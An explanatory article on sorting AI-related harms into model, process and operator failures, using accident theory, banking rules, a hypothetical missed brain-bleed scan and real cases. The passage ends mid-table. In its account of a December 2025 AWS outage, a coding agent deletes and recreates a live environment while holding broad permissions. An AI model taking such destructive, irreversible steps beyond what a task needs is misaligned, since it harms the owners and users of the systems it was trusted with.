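# Model, Process and Operator Failure: How AI Failures Are Classified by Cause

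## What are model, process and operator failures?

When an AI system contributes to harm, the cause may lie in the trained model (model failure), in how an organisation has arranged to use that model (process failure), or in the conduct of the person working with it (operator failure). Aviation, medicine and banking each developed a version of this division in the decades around 2000, for accidents and losses involving aircraft, hospital equipment and pricing formulas, and researchers who study AI incidents have since borrowed from them. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it nearly did.

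### The categories

A model failure occurs when a trained model gives a wrong output or takes a wrong action on a task, and under conditions, that its developer meant it to handle. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. If a hospital runs a model trained on scans of adults on scans of infants, the resulting errors are not model failures, because the developer didn't build the model for infants. Expected errors do count as model failures. For example, if a developer publishes the share of cases that its detection model misses, each miss is still a model failure, even though the deployer knew that some would occur.

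A process failure is a gap or weakness in how an organisation chooses, tests, connects, authorises, changes or monitors the system. Running the adult model on infants is a process failure by the deployer. Developers have process failures too, for instance when they release an updated model without repeating the tests that the old version passed.

The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system at the time of the event, never the company that deploys it. An operator failure occurs when that person does less than the role reasonably requires, given the information, time and authority they had. Taking these limits into account keeps the category small. For example, a supervisor who has a few seconds to veto a decision and cannot see the data behind it does not fail merely by letting the decision stand.

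Ordinary software connects the model to its data, to other programs and to the people who read its outputs. A fault in that software is an integration failure, and classification schemes differ on where to put it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) counts it as part of the system itself. The paper covers AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement between them, and it lists the connecting code, or scaffolding, beside training data and learning methods. In one of its examples, a programming agent leaves a bug uncorrected because it does not observe all the error messages in the terminal. Anyone who saw only the agent's output would blame the model. However, the framework puts a tool with a fault of its own, such as a coding environment with outdated libraries, under "contextual factors". Ezell and colleagues acknowledge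 that system and contextual factors can be hard to separate, and they advise analysts to choose whichever category best points to a remedy. A deployer that wrote the connecting code itself and never tested it could fairly call the same fault a process failure.

### A missed scan

In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys a model that examines head scans for bleeding and flags the urgent ones so that a radiologist reads them first. One morning the model fails to flag a scan that shows a small bleed. The worklist software, which orders the radiologist's scans, moves every unflagged scan to the end of the queue, so this one waits until late afternoon. By then the radiologist is hurrying to clear the list. She takes the lack of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong, spends less time on the scan than the hospital's reading standard requires, and reports it as normal. The next day a doctor finds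 the bleed, too late to prevent lasting damage.

Suppose the investigators also establish what would have happened otherwise. If the scan had been flagged, it would have reached the radiologist within minutes, and she would have read it carefully. If the unflagged scan had kept its place in order of arrival, she would have opened it in mid-morning, when she was still reading every scan in full. If she had read it in full in the late afternoon, she would still have found the bleed in time for treatment.

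Lawyers and accident investigators test whether something caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have occurred without it. Here, the patient would have been safe without any one of the model's miss, the queue rule or the short reading, so each was necessary for the harm and none could have caused it alone.

Removing any one of the three causes would have prevented all of the harm, so the causes are not shares of a whole. If an investigator assigned percentages, each cause would get 100%, for a total of 300%. A split that adds up to 100%, such as half for the model and a quarter each for the hospital and the radiologist, must be based on something else, such as how much each should pay, which can't be determined from the sequence of events.

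Nor does the test supply the labels. The missed flag is a model failure. The queue rule is a process failure if the hospital chose it, and an integration failure if the software was supposed to leave unflagged scans where they were and a fault moved them. The short reading is an operator failure only if the radiologist had time for a longer one. If the hospital had staffed the department so thinly that nobody could meet its reading standard, the short reading becomes evidence of another process failure, although the causal story has not changed at all. (Psychologists call the tendency to accept an automated output without the checking it needs automation bias.)

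Under the but-for test, too many conditions count as causes. The fall that brought the patient to hospital would count as a cause of the missed scan, because without the fall there would have been no scan. Investigators therefore consider only conditions that somebody could have changed. They often single out one as the root cause, usually because correcting it would prevent a repeat, so choosing a root cause is partly choosing a remedy.

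The test can also exclude too much. Suppose the hospital's display of flags was broken on the same morning, so no flag could have moved a scan forward. The model's miss then fails the test, because nobody would have seen a correct flag. The broken display fails it too, because there was no flag to show. A strict investigator who tested each one separately would rule out both. The working definition of a contributing factor is wider for this reason. It includes anything without which the event would have been prevented, less likely or less severe, and a broken display makes a hospital more likely to harm its next patient.

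### Reason's active failures and latent conditions

Older accident theory focused on the person. Heinrich's domino model, from the 1930s, describes an accident as five dominoes falling in a row. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, all but the first domino primarily target the person as the cause, and one is called "fault of the person".

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave the rival view its standard form. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) reviewed disasters including the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge. He found that each had several causes, "each one necessary but singly insufficient", which is the same but-for structure as the missed scan. He divided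 the human contributions by when and where they arise. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate adverse effect, typically by someone at the controls, such as a pilot, train driver or control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision whose damage may not appear until much later, when it combines with a local trigger. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are the most likely to make such decisions.

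The ferry is his clearest case. Its crew left harbour with the bow doors open, which was a clear active failure. But the crew were understaffed and overworked, and management was pressing them hard to meet the docking schedule at Dover. The official inquiry concluded that people in the crew's position had inherited defects in design and management that others had created.

Reason also cited figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants. Its analysts found 387 root causes, a little over two per event. Of the root causes, 52% were human performance problems and 33% were design deficiencies. Of these human performance problems, 43% were deficient procedures or documentation, 18% were lack of knowledge or training, and 16% were failures to follow procedures. Reason concluded that operators had initiated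 only about 8% of all root causes.

That figure depends heavily on which causes the analyst attributes to operators. Failure to follow procedures alone comes to about 8% (16% of 52%). Adding operators' lack of knowledge and miscommunication raises the total to about 21% in the same reports. Reason's general claim still holds, since most causes lie elsewhere under either classification.

Ten years later, Reason (2000) brought the argument to doctors in *Human error*, comparing an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. The slices are alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and written procedures. These are all controls, meaning measures that prevent a failure, detect it or limit its effect. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard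 through.

By this time he had changed his term from latent "failures" to latent "conditions", and he added that the decisions behind them may be mistaken "but they need not be". The change is useful for describing the queue rule, which moves urgent scans forward and therefore moves others back. The hospital may have had good reason to accept that. The rule was a latent condition from the day it took effect, whether or not adopting it was a mistake.

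In Reason's account, latent conditions work in two ways. They can create working conditions that provoke errors, such as time pressure, understaffing or poor equipment, and they can leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. The radiologist's hurry is an error-provoking condition, and the queue rule is a weakness in the defences.

The kind of failure an investigator finds depends on how far back they look. In his article for doctors, Reason wrote that the Chernobyl operators wrongly violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. In his 1990 paper, he had noted that the test plan required them to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and that they removed the remaining defences later, while improvising with an increasingly unstable reactor. An investigator who looked only at what the operators did would find an operator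 failure but miss the process failure in the test plan.

Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions to help prevent accidents. He argued that the exact form of the next unsafe act is hard to foresee, while a latent condition is already present and someone can find and correct it before an accident. He acknowledged that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying and, at least in Britain, legally convenient, but objected that it leaves the conditions that provoke errors in place for the next person. The active and latent categories do not separate blameless acts from blameworthy ones. For that he looked to a "just culture", in which members of an organisation share an understanding of where the line falls. The terms "active" and "latent" became standard in medicine, and *Active Error (or Active Failure)*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality,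 credits him with coining them.

In 1990 he acknowledged that the underlying metaphor, which compares latent failures to pathogens resident in a body, was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were still too vague. He wrote that it would be of little value if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight, after a particular accident in a particular system.

### HFACS and its four levels

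Scott Shappell of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Douglas Wiegmann of the University of Illinois objected that Reason never defined the holes in the cheese in terms of everyday operations, so crash investigators did not know what to look for. Estimates in the literature attributed 70 to 80% of aviation accidents at least partly to human error, but most reporting systems were not based on a theory of human error, and the resulting databases could not show which kinds of error to work on. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) offered a common list of causes, usually known as HFACS. Shappell and Wiegmann derived the first version from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from the Army, the Air Force and the civilian authorities.

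HFACS has four levels, and an investigator works through them backwards from the accident.

Investigators look first at unsafe acts, which are the last failures to occur. These are either errors or violations. A skill-based error is a lapse in a practised task, such as omitting a checklist item. In a decision error, the person acts as intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation. In a perceptual error, the person misjudges what they sense. Violations are deliberate breaches of the rules, and are either routine (habitual, and often tolerated by those in charge) or exceptional.

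Preconditions for unsafe acts are the circumstances of the people involved, such as mental fatigue or poor communication in the cockpit.

Unsafe supervision covers decisions made by the operator's immediate superiors. Shappell and Wiegmann give the example of a supervisor who pairs two inexperienced pilots and sends them at night into weather known to be bad.

Organisational influences are the furthest removed. When an organisation cuts training and flying hours in a lean year, the only pilots supervisors can send on difficult tasks may lack enough practice.

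The scheme's rule for perceptual errors carries over well to AI. A pilot approaching a runway at night over dark, featureless ground may have the illusion that the aircraft is higher than it is. The scheme counts the pilot's wrong response as the perceptual error, not the illusion itself. Similarly, a misleading output on a screen is one factor, and the operator's response to it is another, which an investigator has to establish separately.

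Shappell and Wiegmann were classifying human causes, so their scheme treats a device that gives a wrong answer mainly as part of a person's surroundings. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy*, which applies the four levels in medicine, puts problems with equipment, networking, the human-computer interface and automation under the "technical environment", a precondition for unsafe acts. That category may be enough for a cockpit instrument, but it is too broad for a trained model whose outputs largely determine what the operator looks at and in what order.

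### Two schemes from banking

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. Processes, people and systems look much like process, operator and model failure, but the match is loose. "People" includes employees who steal, and "systems" covers power cuts and telephone lines as well as anything resembling a model. External events, such as natural disasters or attacks by hackers, have no counterpart among the three AI categories, except to the extent that an organisation should have prepared for them.

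The definition is loose because it was written for calculating capital requirements, which don't depend on the cause of a loss. It appears in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), a standard that sets how much capital a bank must hold against operational losses. The calculation multiplies a figure based on the size of the bank's business by a factor that reflects 15 times its average annual operational losses over ten years. A euro lost through a clerk's mistake therefore raises the requirement as much as a euro lost through a software fault. National supervisors may even set the factor to one, in which case past losses don't affect the requirement. Guidelines from BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, use the same definition for the day-to-day management of operational risk.

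Supervisors can ask a bank to sort its losses by type of event. The Basel Committee's list of event types separates failures that an AI investigator would want to keep together. "Model errors" are listed under product flaws, in a category for failures towards clients. "Model / system misoperation" is listed with data-entry mistakes and missed deadlines, in a category for failed transactions. Software faults that disrupt business have their own category. If a bank's model was wrong, badly connected and carelessly used, the bank could record the same episode in any of the three categories.

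In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, which it had written with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as a credit score or the value of a portfolio. They wrote that model risk has two main causes. The model may contain fundamental errors and give inaccurate outputs, or people may use a sound model incorrectly or misunderstand its limits.

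The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) settles how to classify two doubtful cases, integration failures and stale models. An integration failure counts as a model error, because errors can occur "at any point from design through implementation" and implementation includes building the model into the bank's information systems. Using a stale model counts as misuse, because a bank may take a model outside the environment it was designed for either on purpose, by applying it to new products, or inadvertently, by continuing to use it as markets and customers change.

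The agencies wanted banks to look beyond the mathematics of their models, so the new guidance covered development, use and governance. Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, which checks whether a model performs as expected. In a news release from the OCC (2011), its senior economist Mark Levonian compared models to cars, since drivers are at fault in most car accidents. He said many of the model problems of recent years had come from improper use or weak internal governance, not from the models themselves. The release gives no count of cases, so this is a supervisor's judgement from experience. Levonian's comparison also groups improper use and weak governance together as causes outside the model.

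The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC issued the same guidance, as did the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had adopted the 2011 text in 2017. The new guidance drops the two-part list of reasons for model risk. Model risk now depends on a model's inherent risk (its assumptions, complexity and data), its exposure (how much business rests on its output), its purpose and its use. The older distinction remains in one sentence, which states that even a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk if someone misapplies or misuses it.

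The successor is also narrower and softer. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The agencies excluded simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software from the definition of a model. They also left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and AI agents, saying these are new and changing quickly. Other AI models remain covered. Banks must rely on their general risk management for the excluded kinds. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. The financial regulators' best-known distinction between a faulty model and a misused one therefore does not formally extend to chatbots and agents.

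### The scan under each scheme

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that the assumptions in an accident model shape how an analysis is done and, through that, its results. The missed scan can illustrate this. None of the four schemes was written for such a case, and the bank rules do not apply to hospitals, so the entries below apply the definitions by analogy.

| Scheme | The model misses the bleed | The queue rule sends the scan to the end | The radiologist trusts the missing flag |
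|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | A technical fault that acts as a trigger; a latent condition if it goes back to a design decision | Latent condition | Active failure |
| HFACS (Shappell and Wiegmann) | Precondition: technical environment | Organisational influence | Unsafe act: a decision error, or a routine violation if short readings had become a habit |
| Operational risk (Basel Committee) | Systems | Processes, or systems if a software fault caused it | People |
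| SR 11-7 (Federal Reserve and OCC) | Error in the model, if it misses more than its design objective allows | Incorrect use, or an error in the model if a software fault caused it | Incorrect use |

The schemes agree most closely about the radiologist. Reason, Shappell and Wiegmann set out to explain what people do, and they had more terms for a person who does too little than for a machine that gives a wrong answer. The bank supervisors had terms for the machine's errors, but their "incorrect use" covers both the hospital's rule and the radiologist's short reading, so a manager relying on it would not know whether to rewrite the rule or talk to the radiologist. Sorting AI failures into model, process and operator combines the supervisors' interest in the model with the safety researchers' distinction between the organisation and the individual. Neither tradition has an agreed place for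 the software between the model and the operator, so an investigator has to state which convention applies before counting an integration failure.

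## What depends on the label a failure gets?

Four decisions depend on whether people call an event a model, process or operator failure. The organisation has to choose what to repair, and courts, insurers and the parties have to settle who pays. Someone has to judge whether a reporting rule covers the event and which authority to tell. Other organisations with similar systems have to decide whether to treat it as a warning. The company involved often announces a label before outsiders have seen any evidence, and it may have commercial reasons to prefer a particular one.

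### The AWS outage of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it in-house. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the servers and settings that the system ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which also includes Amazon's replies. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

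The newspaper's sources said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS normally required it. A senior employee also described a second outage, involving another of the company's AI tools, and called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied on its news site that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and told Reuters the same. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a shorter version, "user error, not AI error". Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

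Any of the three labels could fit the December outage, and each would send the repair to different people.

| Label | What would justify it | Repair it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Model failure | Kiro destroyed a live environment when a smaller change would have done the job | Kiro's developers train or restrict it so that it avoids irreversible steps, or always asks before taking one |
| Process failure | AWS let the agent use an engineer's full permissions, with no second approval | AWS narrows the permissions and requires a colleague to approve changes to live systems |
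| Operator failure | An engineer who had the time and knowledge to check the plan let it run unchecked | AWS trains, instructs or disciplines its engineers |

The case for a model failure is plausible but incomplete. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources disclosed what the engineers had asked Kiro to do. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is routine in cloud computing when nobody depends on the old copy, so the decision may have been wrong only because the system was live. Whether the decision was a model failure depends partly on whether Kiro had information showing that the system was live.

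An operator failure is harder to establish than the phrase "user error" suggests. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. Either the engineer approved the deletion, which would suggest an operator failure, or somebody had changed the default. The senior employee said that engineers let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests a changed default, but Amazon has not confirmed it. If the engineer did not know how far the permissions reached, whoever set them made the mistake.

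The process label has the most support because both accounts of the outage include facts that fit it. Amazon traced the outage to a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). Deciding what a system may do is part of authorising it, which is the organisation's job. Amazon's explanation therefore describes a process failure in the terms used here, unless the engineer broke a rule in setting up the role.

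Access control is a reasonable choice of root cause, though Amazon's argument for it is stronger than its wording. Amazon said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual command. That is true of the permissions, since an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. Correcting the role guards against mistakes by careless people, faulty scripts and any AI agent, including Kiro, so it offers broader protection than correcting Kiro alone.

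However, the argument shows only that the outage could not have happened without the permissions. It also required Kiro's decision, since an agent with the same permissions and a less drastic plan would have deleted nothing. The role of AI then depends on how often an agent deletes something that a competent engineer would have left alone. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

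After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and added staff training. The Decoder wrote that these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. They suggest that AWS considered the missing second approval worth correcting, which makes it a contributing factor. But this doesn't imply that Kiro acted wrongly, because a second reviewer also catches human mistakes. Outsiders also shouldn't treat a new safeguard as an admission of fault. American courts generally refuse to admit later repairs as proof of negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them.

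AWS's adoption target also belongs on the process side. Managers wanted 80% of engineers to use the tool every week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A target like that could encourage people to give an agent work they would otherwise do themselves, although nobody has reported that it influenced the engineers in December.

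Amazon used the same words about a separate set of outages on its shopping site. It said only one of them involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. The wrong advice could be a model failure, but the tool may have been working as designed if it accurately repeated an outdated page. The outdated page and the systems that let the error spread are process failures. Following the advice was an operator failure only if the engineer had some reason to doubt it. Amazon said it updated its internal guidance, which may help the next engineer, but the wiki would still be out of date unless somebody also corrected it.

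### Who pays

In the Kiro case the label hardly affects who bears the loss, because Amazon built the agent, deployed it and employed the engineers. It would have mattered a great deal if another company had been using Kiro. Amazon also told The Decoder that Kiro "puts developers in control" and that users need to configure which actions it can take. In a dispute with a customer, that would be an argument that the customer should pay.

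A Canadian case tested a similar argument. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

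In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The airline also said Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link, but the tribunal answered that he had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

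Air Canada blamed the chatbot software and then the person using it, but the tribunal held the airline responsible as the deployer. The tribunal never learned why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because the airline supplied no information about what kind of system it was. A deployer that owes its customers accurate information can therefore lose a case over a model failure that nobody has diagnosed. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning in this case rests on ordinary negligence.

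If the product itself is found to be defective, a different defendant, the manufacturer, can be held liable. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive that it replaces.

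Suppose the hospital that missed the bleed was in the EU and bought its model after that date. If the model was defective, the patient can claim compensation from its manufacturer. The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

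A product is legally defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a model failure is not automatically a defect. A model that misses a small share of bleeds, at a rate its developer has published and doctors accept, might not be defective, even though each miss is a model failure. A product can also be defective when its trained model works well, for example because its instructions omit an important warning.

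If the hospital's queue rule caused the failure, the patient usually has to show under national law that the hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a companion directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A hospital that substantially modifies the model and puts the new version into service can become liable as a manufacturer.

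If the radiologist read the scan carelessly, the hospital will normally pay as her employer. Under the directive, a mistake by a third party such as the radiologist does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective model owes the patient. This rule fits the causal analysis of the missed scan, in which each cause was necessary for all of the harm. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. If the injured person misused the product, however, a court can reduce the compensation or refuse it.

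The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not compensate purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim under it. It would therefore not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. A business that lost access to Cost Explorer could not claim either and would have to rely on its contract with AWS.

### Who hears about it

Legal reporting duties vary by sector and country, but many depend on both whether a product malfunctioned and how serious the harm was. A company that records an event as user error may conclude that it has no AI incident to report. The label can also determine who receives the report. In many countries, a hospital would report a fault in the scan model to the medical device regulator, a dangerous queue rule to a patient-safety body, and serious misconduct by a radiologist to her professional regulator. If the hospital settles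 on one label too early, the other authorities may never hear of the case.

Amazon reviewed the Kiro outage through its internal "Correction of Error" process, but TechRadar reports that AWS never shared the resulting report publicly. Other companies that run coding agents would want to know what Kiro had been told to do, whether anyone had switched off its requests for authorisation, and who had set the permissions. Instead, they have an account from unnamed employees and a rebuttal. The facts that both sides accept suggest that an agent should not automatically receive all the permissions of the engineer who starts it, but companies that read the words "user error" might conclude that the outage holds no lesson for them.

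### Blaming AI for the outages of November 2026

Amazon denied that AI had caused an outage, even though an AI agent took the decisive step. In November 2026, a US cabinet member suggested that AI had caused outages, but nobody had shown that it took any step in them.

Microsoft's email and Teams services went down on Thursday 12 November for nearly 24 hours. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States. On Monday, customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble making payments, and United Airlines briefly delayed its departures. That evening the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a technology expert had said to him, "I believe that it's the SI", short for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the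 expert's theory was that programs which write and repair their own code could overwhelm older systems.

Mullin was relaying the opinion of one expert, whom he would not name. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that he offered no technical evidence and identified no AI program. He partly contradicted the expert's opinion in the same interview, describing the incidents as "all individually unrelated" and saying he was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks. Fortune nevertheless ran Lichtenberg's article under a headline about rogue AI attacking bank accounts and airline tickets.

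The organisations affected gave other explanations. Microsoft called its outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue*. Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the trouble to a release the bank had rolled out earlier that day. United said its technology problem was not a cybersecurity issue, according to Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). The FAA blamed a flood of data that destabilised old equipment, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the agency's new AI tool, SMART, was not involved.

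These denials deserve some caution. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Marcus Rogers of Purdue University objected that organisations were ruling out a cyberattack while admitting they did not yet know the cause. He suggested that some were saying little because they feared shareholder lawsuits. The same objection applies to an early denial that AI was involved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were fully candid and that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact, but he had no proof either.

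Microsoft later published a detailed report. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, a change that the company began rolling out in July had left a hidden defect on its gateway servers. Load tests missed it because they used different traffic and older hardware with fewer processor cores. On 12 November, while about 14% of capacity was offline for maintenance, an automated system moved Teams traffic onto a gateway that also handled email. The overload spread from server to server until more than 80% of those in North America had stopped responding. Microsoft again ruled out AI tools as a cause. This is the company's own account, but outsiders can compare it with other records, and other cloud providers can learn from it to run load tests on the hardware they use. Apple blamed its 17 November outage on an unspecified internal update,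 which gives other companies little to learn from.

The ground stop is a different kind of evidence because the parties had reasons to contradict one another. On 30 November the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reported that L3Harris had asked the manufacturer for a software change. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reported that the chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, had already said that the device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary feature switched on.

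Duffy sided with the manufacturer, telling senators on 2 December that "this was our vendor's error," according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. He also blamed inadequate monitoring of the network and conceded that the FAA should have supervised its contractor far better. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

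Each explanation makes a different party responsible for the repair, and probably for its cost. L3Harris wanted new software from the manufacturer, the manufacturer pointed to the contractor's settings, and Senator Tammy Duckworth told Duffy that his department should have supervised the contractor "every step of the way". L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise would both have benefited from blaming the FAA's own AI tool, but neither did so in these public accounts, which supports Duffy's denial more strongly than his own word does.

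AI may still have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI tools now find software vulnerabilities so quickly that companies and agencies have to patch many systems at once, which strains systems not built for that pace. Walker (2026) adds in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that engineers who write code faster with AI can overwhelm the people who review it. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that the outages were a decades-old kind of cascading failure and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Outage counts don't show whether AI contributed. Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

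Even if Warner is right, "AI caused the outage" would be a poor guide to what needs fixing. If an AI tool correctly finds a security flaw, and a bank's payment system stops because the bank rushed out a patch without adequate testing, the failure is in the bank's process, not the tool. The bank needs a safer way to release urgent patches.

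## What categories have AI failure taxonomies proposed?

A taxonomy of AI failures can sort incidents by the cause of the harm or by the type of harm. A harm taxonomy would record the missed scan as a physical injury to a patient, whether the model, the queue rule or the radiologist had caused it. A cause taxonomy would record the model's missed flag, the queue rule and the radiologist's short reading, even if the patient had recovered fully. People can use harm records to decide whom to protect or compensate, and cause records to decide what to repair.

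Some schemes mix kinds of harm with reasons for harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI, labels incidents with two lists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one for causes and one for "risk domains". The domain list, on the database's *MIT* page, includes discrimination, privacy and misinformation, which are mostly kinds of harm. But its most common subheading, with 253 incidents, is "lack of capability or robustness", which is a reason for harm. If an unreliable hiring model rejects qualified women, a coder could file the case under discrimination because of its result, or under lack of capability because of its cause. Recorded discrimination might then fall only because coders had begun to prefer the other heading.

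In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) keep cause and harm in separate fields. They compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and found that neither had a standard field for cause. Causes are harder to record than harms because reporters can usually establish who was hurt but seldom see a company's test records, permissions or code.

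### Machine, workflow, interface and human

The closest match to model, process and operator failure comes from an interdisciplinary group led from the University of Cambridge. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which a person takes part in or supervises an automated decision. It first classifies the ways of arranging human and machine, then the ways those arrangements fail.

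For the arrangements they borrowed from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Chiodo and colleagues treat the person as the oracle. They call a question a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of outputs possible. The power to stop the machine does not count. They distinguish three arrangements:

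- In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries. The person can halt it but cannot change what it computes.
- In an endpoint action, the machine makes exactly one real query and then stops, and the person's answer is the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In an involved interaction, the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

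Their example is a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, it proposes one route, which the driver takes or ignores. In an endpoint action, it offers several and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, the driver might start by saying she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, what she has to bring and who is coming along, and may end up recommending the train. The missed scan was an endpoint action, because the software put the scans in order and the radiologist then decided what to report.

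The number of questions a system asks is not enough to identify the arrangement. A planner that asks the driver 20 fixed yes-or-no questions could, in principle, instead compute a route for every combination of answers and offer them all at the end, in a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options. The two designs are nearly equivalent mathematically, although the first seems to involve the driver closely and no driver could use the list produced by the second. A developer can also build a system that asks questions and ignores the answers. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that showing that a human is present is much easier than showing how much the human contributes.

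Courts have also faced the difficulty of distinguishing human decisions from automated ones. The credit-scoring company SCHUFA sold banks scores that predicted whether applicants would repay, and the banks made the lending decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the banks relied on the scores so heavily that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision. A classification based on the organisation chart would have recorded only the banks' final decision, and recorded it as human.

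Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five categories and test the categories on a well-documented accident. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. This arrangement counts as trivial monitoring because the employee could brake or steer but could not otherwise influence the software's decisions.

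| Category | Examples of failures | How it applied to the Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Wrong or biased outputs, unexpected inputs | The software did not recognise the pedestrian |
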